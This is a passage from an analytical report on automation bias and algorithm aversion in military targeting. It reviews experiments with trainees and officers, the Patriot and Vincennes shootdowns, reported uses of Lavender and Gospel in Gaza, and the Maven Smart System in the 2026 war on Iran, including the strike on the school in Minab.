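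The labels still had no statistically significant effect. When the video was clear, trainees decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong labels. When it was blurred, they decided correctly slightly more often with wrong labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent).

The object the person held mattered far more. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers and software both encounter unfamiliar objects in war. For a person in military clothing with a wrong label on the screen, they estimated a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if he held the rifle and a 32 per cent chance if he held the camera. With blurred video, the figures were 87 and 20 per cent. In these scenes, then, the trainees shot most of the people holding a camera. The officer might make the same mistake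 with a man carrying an irrigation pipe.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, with clear video, trainees decided correctly in 96.1 per cent of cases where they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of cases where they should have shot. This is hard to reconcile with the camera result. The caption of the chart these numbers come from suggests that the decisions were instead grouped by what the trainee did. On that reading, trainees who held fire were nearly always right, and trainees who shot were wrong almost a third of the time. That would fit the camera result closely and would mean that trainees fired too readily.

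This result is weak evidence that soldiers ignore software, because about half of the labels were wrong and a trainee who ignored them all lost very little. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add that the researchers had warned everyone beforehand that labels could be inaccurate. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Several also found the clips slow, and people who have time to look for themselves need a label less.

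The study was also too small to rule out effects that would matter in practice. In the blurred clips with the rifle and the camera, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. This large and surprising difference was not statistically significant with only 27 people, so the study could also have missed a real harm of similar size.

After each clip, the trainees said whether they thought they had decided correctly. They were overwhelmingly confident even when wrong, and more confident with blurred video than with clear video. An officer's certainty about what she saw is therefore poor evidence that she identified it correctly, with or without the software.

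### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include the military's future generals and admirals. Lushenko gave the officers no advice to follow or reject. He obtained nearly a hundred usable responses, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, and the sample does not represent the services as a whole.

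Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, and the numbers of civilians it killed and soldiers it saved. The officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features varied independently, so he could estimate how much each one affected the rating.

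Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust, while adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made no difference. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the highest number.

Nearly all of these averages are on the trusting side of the midpoint, so although the officers are certainly selective, the ratings are weak evidence for Lushenko's conclusion that they are sceptical of AI. The ratings also seem to mix expectations that a technology will perform reliably, which is how Lushenko defines trust, with views about which deaths are acceptable. One officer explained that he would accept civilian deaths if the system "saves at least as many US soldiers", but a system could cause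 the same number of civilian deaths every time and be perfectly reliable.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The students trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This seems at odds with the good performance of the West Point cadets, who belong to the same generation. One explanation may be that people judge a machine described to them differently from a picture in front of them. The pilots' response to the false engine-fire message shows that people can say they are cautious about a machine and still defer to it.

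### Why the results seem to disagree

| Study | Participants | What they did | Was some advice wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identified aircraft, then kept or changed the answer after advice | Yes, about half | As background in AI increased, switching on AI advice rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | The same aircraft task | Yes, about half | Predicted rate of following wrong advice: 8.3% for cadets, 18.2% for civilians |
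| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Decided whether to approve strikes on a replica targeting system | None reported | Less approval when information came from the system than from human officers; more detail removed the gap |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Shot or held fire at a person on video | Yes, about half of the labels | No significant effect of labels on correct decisions |
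| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Rated their trust in described technologies | They received no advice | Trust rose with precision and human control and fell with civilian deaths |

Most of these results could be true of the same person. A sergeant might approve fewer strikes on a program's recommendation than on a colleague's, follow the program's wrong advice one time in twelve, ignore labels he has just seen fail, and say in a survey that he trusts precise systems. Only the aircraft and Australian experiments gave people wrong advice and recorded how they responded.

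The West Point and Israeli results still differ in that the cadets treated advice from an AI and from a human much alike, while the Israeli personnel did not. The stakes may explain this, since the Israeli gap was widest when many civilians would die, and the aeroplane pictures included no civilians. The Israeli participants may also have had stronger views about targeting software after years of news coverage. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

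The order of events could also matter. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before receiving any advice, which tends to make people rely on the advice less. The officer at the line cannot answer before the advice arrives. The Australian trainees could not either, but they said they soon had reason to disregard the labels.

None of the experiments that included wrong advice used a system that was usually right. This is a weakness because usually reliable systems drew more automation-bias errors in the laboratory. An officer who has had months of reliable alerts is in a very different position from a trainee who catches the software in a mistake within minutes, so these studies may underestimate how often she would make such errors. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that future experiments use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, which would help.

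All five studies also tested people one at a time, without a superior who expected an answer. Kahn and colleagues note that an army could order its personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Cadets who resist bad advice on their own might then follow it because the procedure requires it, and whoever wrote the procedure would be at fault.

### The evidence for algorithm aversion among soldiers

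The Israeli study offers the best evidence of aversion because it compared human and machine sources directly and had many military participants. The Australian trainees' loss of trust after one mistake is consistent with aversion and with civilian research on how people react when they see a program fail. The West Point figure of 44 per cent is probably the weakest evidence because it is unclear which trials it includes, even though it looks the most dramatic.

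Refusing to follow software can be sound judgment rather than aversion, however, as when someone disregards labels that are wrong half the time. In the Israeli study, the lower approval rate is a mistake only if the system deserved as much trust as the human officers, and the reported results do not show that it did. Soldiers might be reasoning well when they demand more evidence from a new machine before killing civilians on its advice.

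Under a ceasefire, the effect of aversion would depend on what the software recommended. An officer who distrusts a recommendation to strike will hold fire more often, and most such recommendations are wrong once attackers have become rare. But aversion is not a reliable safeguard. The Australian trainees disregarded the labels, trusted their own eyes, and often shot people who were holding a camera. Correct labels could have prevented some of those shots if the trainees had believed them.

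The system in the earlier example produced 49 false alarms for every 1,000 movements under the ceasefire. If an officer accepted false alarms at the West Point rates, he or she would act wrongly about four times at 8.3 per cent and about nine times at 18.2 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because the cadets were looking at pictures of aeroplanes and no one has shown that their error rate applies to people on a ceasefire line.

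### The missing ceasefire experiment

None of the five studies sets its task under a ceasefire, and no other experiment found so far does either. Lushenko's descriptions concern a large war, and the aircraft task has no rules of engagement. The Australian order to wait for hostile intent resembles a ceasefire rule, but the trainees were covering a patrol in hostile territory, and they worked under the same order throughout, so they never had to unlearn a more permissive one.

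In the aircraft and Australian experiments, participants who correctly identified the object or threat also knew the right answer. They had to judge whether an aeroplane was friendly, or whether a person was threatening the patrol with a weapon or just holding a camera or phone. Under a ceasefire, a correct identification may not be enough to decide whether to fire, as with the enemy soldier digging in his trench. Nobody has measured how often people fire in such cases because the system has labelled the target "enemy".

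A simple experiment could test whether habits from open war persist under a ceasefire. Using clips like the Australian ones, researchers would begin with open war, in which trainees may shoot any enemy soldier and the labels are nearly always right. After an hour they would announce a ceasefire, forbid fire except against an attack that is under way or imminent, and make attackers rare, but leave the software unchanged. The later clips would include farmers whom the software mislabels as fighters, attackers it misses, and soldiers with shovels whom it correctly labels as enemies. A control group would see the same later clips under the same ceasefire order, without the hour of war. If the trainees who began with open war shot more of the farmers and soldiers with shovels than the control group did, the researchers would have direct evidence that the habits persist. To separate trust in the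 software from a general readiness to shoot, they would need to run both groups again with no labels on the screen.

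## Investigations of the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Writers on automation bias often cite two shootdowns by American air-defence systems. In 2003 a Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado over Kuwait, and in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner. The usual interpretation is that the Patriot crew trusted incorrect information from its system, whereas the Vincennes crew made the opposite error. Unlike the participants in the experiments, both crews had real weapons and thought they were under attack. Both fired under self-defence rules, but neither was operating under a ceasefire, so any lessons for the officer at a ceasefire line have to be inferred.

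### The Tornado over Kuwait

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had begun to descend towards its base. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw on their screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

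The Patriot computer classified missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq.

The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two types of IFF query in use. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although an IFF system without power might not have answered either type.

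The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own. The crew still launched the missile, though FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the system was in "autonomous mode" is easy to misread as saying otherwise. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic.

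The US Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training covered mostly generic threats and did not cover spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew followed its rules of engagement, which the board considered too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

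Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, says that the operators could have overridden the computer but chose to trust it, partly because they lacked proper training. The inquiry partly supports this, since the crew relied on a wrong classification and their training encouraged them to. But they had very little evidence against the classification. The lack of a reply to the IFF query seemed to confirm the threat, but the computer already treated it as one sign of a hostile missile, so it added little independent evidence. Waiting would have helped, but only a crew that already doubted the classification would have risked it. A crew whose trust in the system was well calibrated might also have fired, given the same display and only a minute to decide.

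### The second look

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a later shootdown in which nobody decided to fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of what went wrong in 2003.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic firing mode but put their launchers on standby. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and instead hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

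The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had judged that they should fire. In this case, the commanders had added a human check, but the order to ready the launchers also allowed them to fire. The director did not realize that he was approving an attack, so more scepticism about the computer's classification would not have helped.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by the senior officers who reviewed it. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Its Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and could guide missiles to them. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes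 after takeoff, the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew's first mistake was labeling the airliner an F-14. An identification supervisor saw an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner never sent that code. His equipment was set to the distance of the airport and did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. He reported a possible F-14, and another operator attached "F-14" to the aircraft's symbol on a large screen. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings.

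Recent experience also made a fighter seem more likely. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. A captain could easily conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was military, even though hundreds of commercial flights crossed the region every day.

The tactical information coordinator, who passed reports to the command team, then began to announce that the aircraft was descending. The ship's tapes show that the plane climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles struck it at 13,500 feet. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

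Rogers was working under peacetime rules of engagement. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the USS Stark in 1987, commanders had received revised rules that stressed their authority to act on hostile intent. An aircraft diving at a warship shows hostile intent much more clearly than one climbing away on an airline route. The false report of a descent therefore helped satisfy the condition meant to restrain him. An order to fire only at people who are about to attack, like the one at the ceasefire line, can fail in the same way.

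### Did the crew reject correct data?

In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The Georgetown University report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024) also says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

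Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the Vincennes shootdown that Aegis, the ship's combat system, was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", according to the US Department of Defense report. Aegis had the correct height, speed and IFF code, but it gave the crew no recommendation to reject. An operator had entered the aircraft as "unknown, assumed enemy" within the first minute.

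The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude as it changed. Only small readouts at individual consoles did. Rogers's main air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him, but he passed on his colleagues' increasingly agitated reports without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. He relied too much on his colleagues, and nothing in his testimony suggests that he distrusted the computer. The inquiry does not describe anyone studying the correct altitude and refusing to believe it.

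Investigators never established where the false reports of a descent came from. Two Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack misperceives whatever doesn't fit. *Machine Failing* (2024), which traces several military accidents to the way contractors developed the software, favours explanations involving the design of Aegis. The system did not show operators whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to compare altitude readings from different moments during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued hard for such an indicator. Someone may also have mistaken the decreasing distance to the aircraft for a decreasing altitude.

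The crew may also have read another plane's data. *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction in which Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the operators, and 4474 then passed to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked for 4474 would have seen that plane's data. Fogarty's timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and getting an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The Vincennes later reported its supposed fighter at 445 knots, when the airliner was flying at about 385. The similar speeds are suggestive, but the distant plane was then at 11,900 feet, and the ship reported 7,800.

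If this explanation is right, the crew accepted accurate computer data about the wrong aircraft, which is closer to over-reliance than to aversion. The best support for the usual reading is Fogarty's opinion that Rogers might not have fired if the computer had been his only source of information, but even that opinion is about neglecting the data. The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

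### How the Army and Navy shaped reliance

Hawley traces the Patriot crews' trust to choices the Army made over two decades. Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a defender would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft and much more ambiguity. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was delighted with the results, which outside analysts disputed, and came to rely on the mode. It also cut its crews' training and experience, and much of the remaining training was rote drills.

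Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. He does not want to remove the automation, because he thinks a large missile salvo would overwhelm operators who trusted it too little.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities, including firing without human input. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors take part in identifying each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it alone. They describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human, and point out that both services had disasters.

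The evidence is stronger for the Army, since the British board separately found that crews had learned to trust the system. The comparison's evidence for the Navy's attitude comes partly from a 1991 training manual, which dates from three years after the shootdown. That manual warns that IFF equipment can fail, but it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives, so its advice would not have saved Flight 655. The two accidents also differed in many other ways, including workload and screen design, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference was due to doctrine.

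### What accident inquiries can show

A good inquiry can show how a failure happened, sometimes second by second. The Patriot and Vincennes cases refute the claim that a person with the power to refuse will always catch a machine's mistake, but they cannot show how often people miss one. Investigators study errors that killed someone and seldom study false alarms that a crew dismissed. Suppose Patriot crews saw 20 false tracks in 2003 and held fire on 18, or saw only two and fired at both. The inquiries into the two Patriot shootdowns could read almost identically in either case.

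Counts of Patriot engagements give the share that went wrong, but they leave out the occasions when a crew looked at a track and correctly held fire. Hawley says that two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles hit friendly aircraft, while *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements. In the third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

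Hindsight makes bias look more important than it may have been. Once investigators know that the aircraft was an airliner, the correct altitude stands out from everything else on the ship's consoles. Rogers had to weigh it, or its absence, against more than a dozen signs of hostility that he later listed. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias.

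Coco contrasts the Patriot crew with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did nothing. Petrov seems wise and the crew biased partly because both alarms were false. If the Tornado had been a missile, the crew's decision to fire after one minute would have been seen as the result of good training.

Warnings written before an accident are more persuasive because nobody could have fitted them to the outcome. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the danger of using Patriot in automatic mode, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything. But a general warning about automation will fit many accidents, and Hawley says his field can predict the kinds of error people will make much better than how many they will make or when.

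Inquiries also depend on what investigators can recover and where they look. In his first public account, Crowe said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's tapes showed otherwise, though several of the crew still remembered a descent. But the tapes could not show what Rogers and his adviser, the two most important people, had called up on their own consoles, so investigators had to rely on testimony. Fogarty's report mentions Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis, according to *Machine Failing*.

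### Lessons for systems that learn from data

Unlike much recent targeting software, Patriot and Aegis followed rules that engineers had written. This difference matters most when investigators try to diagnose and correct a mistake. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria, see why a descending Tornado met them, and conclude that they were too broad. A system that learned to recognize missiles from examples may have no written criteria to examine or narrow.

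The other failures did not depend on how the software reached its answer. A crew without a radio link to its headquarters lacks the same information whether its software follows written rules or uses a learned classifier, and a director who forgets which mode his launchers are in can still fire them by accident. Training can teach people to trust either kind of software just as readily, but an army would discover misplaced trust in different ways. Before the war, someone could have compared Patriot's criteria with the flight path of a returning jet. With a learned system, the army would probably have to fly the jet past it with the IFF switched off and see what appeared on the screen.

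## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Nobody has published an investigation of the recent wars in Gaza and Iran comparable to that of the Vincennes shootdown, whose investigators had the ship's tapes and the crew's testimony. In these wars, armies used decision-support systems to propose thousands of targets. Public knowledge of how humans reviewed them comes mainly from the armies' own statements and from journalists, whose sources are mostly anonymous officers and officials. The reports below concern active fighting, when commanders could approve many strikes that a ceasefire would have ruled out.

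### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military's two best-known systems are Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which recommends people. Human Rights Watch has documented several automated tools that Israel uses in Gaza, and says some of them use AI.

In a 2023 interview, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, described a machine that produced targets, which most writers believe was the system called Gospel. He said that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 2021 war the machine produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. These figures are close to the hypothetical ones Shereshevsky used to illustrate how lawful targets could multiply.

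In November 2023 the military said on its website that Gospel gives a researcher a recommendation, and that the goal is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification completely. That is an odd measure of success, because the two will also match if the researcher copies the recommendation.

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from Abraham (2024), who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *'Lavender'*, an article in +972 Magazine and Local Call. By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, such as changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. It then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to either group's military wing. People who scored above a cut-off became potential targets, and in the first weeks of the war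 the list reached as many as 37,000 names.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and concluded that about 90 per cent had links to the armed groups. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's choices without examining the reasons for them. One officer, who described himself as a stamp of approval, recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, because the groups have no women in their fighting ranks.

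If the 10 per cent error rate in the sample held for the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were listed by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. Abraham's sources said that the mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, and people who shared a fighter's name or had his old phone. They also said that broadening the definition of a Hamas operative made the list longer and brought in more police and civil defence workers. If so, the 90 per cent accuracy figure applies only to the list that the staff sampled. A commander who loosened the definition and kept quoting 90 per cent would have been trusting the software too much, even if every officer below him followed the procedure.

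In twenty seconds, an officer could hear a woman's voice on an intercepted call and remove her from the list, but could not find out that a man was a policeman. According to Abraham's sources, the procedure had no step for catching the second kind of mistake, so an officer could follow it exactly and still approve the strike.

The short reviews were also partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 people working eight-hour shifts could finish in a month. Longer reviews were therefore feasible, though slow for an army that wanted to strike at once.

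### The Israeli denial and the commanders' thresholds

In April 2024, the Israeli military denied the central claims, telling the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said the output is not a list of people whom troops may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

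Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that ranks people by their links to an armed group could fit both descriptions. The disagreement over review is more substantial, because Abraham's sources said that the army had expressly allowed them to skip the independent examination, and the denial contradicts that. If they had said only that officers in a hurry skipped a required examination, both accounts could be true. Neither side has published the orders. The twenty-second figure comes from one officer's memory of his own work and may cover only one check among several, so it cannot serve as an average.

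Later reporting puts more emphasis on decisions made higher in the chain of command. The Washington Post investigation *Israel built an 'AI factory' for war* (Dwoskin, December 2024) reported that before the war, the intelligence unit using Lavender required two pieces of information from human sources to confirm a prediction, but at the start of the war it required only one. A soldier told the newspaper that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any confirmation.

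Dwoskin also reported a change in how many civilian deaths the army would accept. A former military legal adviser said that in the 2014 war the limit was one civilian for a senior militant. According to testimonies collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli veterans' group, it rose to about 15 for a low-ranking militant. The military replied that its tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. In the same month, Kingsley and colleagues (2024) reported in the New York Times article *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's attacks but said they remained lawful.

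Commanders set the score at which a man became a target, how much confirmation was required, and how many bystanders could be killed with him. These choices explain more of the reported harm than officers' deference to the software does. Even an officer who distrusted Lavender entirely would have had orders that required only one piece of confirmation. This also fits the Israeli experiment, which found aversion to software rather than deference to it.

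Automation bias may explain why some soldiers attacked without any confirmation. They may have believed the software or obeyed someone who did. Some officers told reporters that they trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. That could be reasonable if the mechanism was better at the job, but a sample of several hundred names, checked by their own organization, was weak evidence that it was.

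Outdated information also caused mistakes. Abraham described another program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted staff when a listed man entered his family home. Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing, and an officer said he had attacked houses when the target was no longer inside. More scepticism about Lavender's score would not have prevented this, because the man might have been correctly identified but gone out.

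### The Maven Smart System in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, which analysts used to consult on separate systems. The software labels objects of interest, such as vehicles. Analysts are still responsible for validating the labels, which the software makes "quick and straightforward". This saves time when a label is correct, but it may also make it easier to approve a wrong one without enough scrutiny.

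Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that staff can also plan the strike in the same program by clicking and dragging, and that Maven draws on large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven therefore produced descriptions, rankings and recommendations, and a reviewer could see all three on one screen.

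O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that credits Reuters, reports 13,500 US strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

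A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people work at once and staff may have prepared some of the files long before the war. Calculating the time per target would require knowing how many reviewers there were, how many recommendations they refused, and when they opened each file, and none of this is public.

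Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that a target is legitimate. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with military success. According to reporting that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, though the war continued afterwards.

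Cooper said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI "is not making lethal decisions". Neither official said what rank of officer approved a typical strike, what that officer saw, or how long the officer had. CNN notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

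Reviewers would also have needed to know how accurate Maven was. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the 2026 software, but they show that the Pentagon can compare Maven's accuracy with that of human analysts. An up-to-date comparison would help readers judge whether reviewers in the Iran war relied on Maven too much.

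### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. O'Connor gives a toll of 156, including 120 children. The school shared a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guards' navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target.

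President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible for the strike on the school. By 11 March, a preliminary military inquiry had found that the United States was responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported. Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The building had once been part of the base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and Defense One (2026) adds that the agency apparently missed the change. Separate sources told The Washington Post (2026) that they also believed the United States had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error.

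The fullest account of the later Pentagon review comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes the Bloomberg report, but its headline overstates it. According to the summary, the investigators blamed old intelligence, cuts to staff who worked on protecting civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure.

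A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. Three sources also told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

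These accounts overlap enough to establish, for practical purposes, that the United States hit the school and that its target data were years out of date. They also establish that human review failed, if review includes checking whether a target file is still accurate. Far more verification was feasible here than at the ceasefire line, because the target was a building that could not move, the evidence was in commercial satellite images, and the attacker chose the date of the attack.

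Whether AI contributed is much less clear, and the reports describe several ways it could have. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If it did, it may have repeated the wrong label from the intelligence database, in which case the same recommendation could have been made without AI. Semafor's sources blamed people and old data. Semafor also reported that reviewers who did not compare new satellite images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

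Maven may also have contributed by enabling a very fast campaign. According to Erfan's summary, staff condensed hours of building and vetting target lists into minutes. If so, the software could have worked as intended, and the harm would have come from how commanders used the time it saved.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. This is the report closest to automation bias, and if the staff skipped a check because of that expectation, they made an omission error. But after the strike Palantir added a function that re-reviews the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies, which suggests that the earlier version had no such function or a much weaker one. In that case, the staff would have misunderstood what the software did more than they overestimated how well it did it. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is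 not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

No published document shows what Maven displayed about the school, who looked at it, or whether that person had doubts. An AI contribution is plausible, and Bloomberg reported that the investigators believed there was one, but the public evidence does not establish it. There is even less public evidence on whether anyone deferred to a recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely right, but it does not show what that person knew.

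Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing practice. Lawfare likewise blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. Both explanations would fit the case of a school that records had listed as a military building for about a decade before the war.

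### Four explanations for a bad approval

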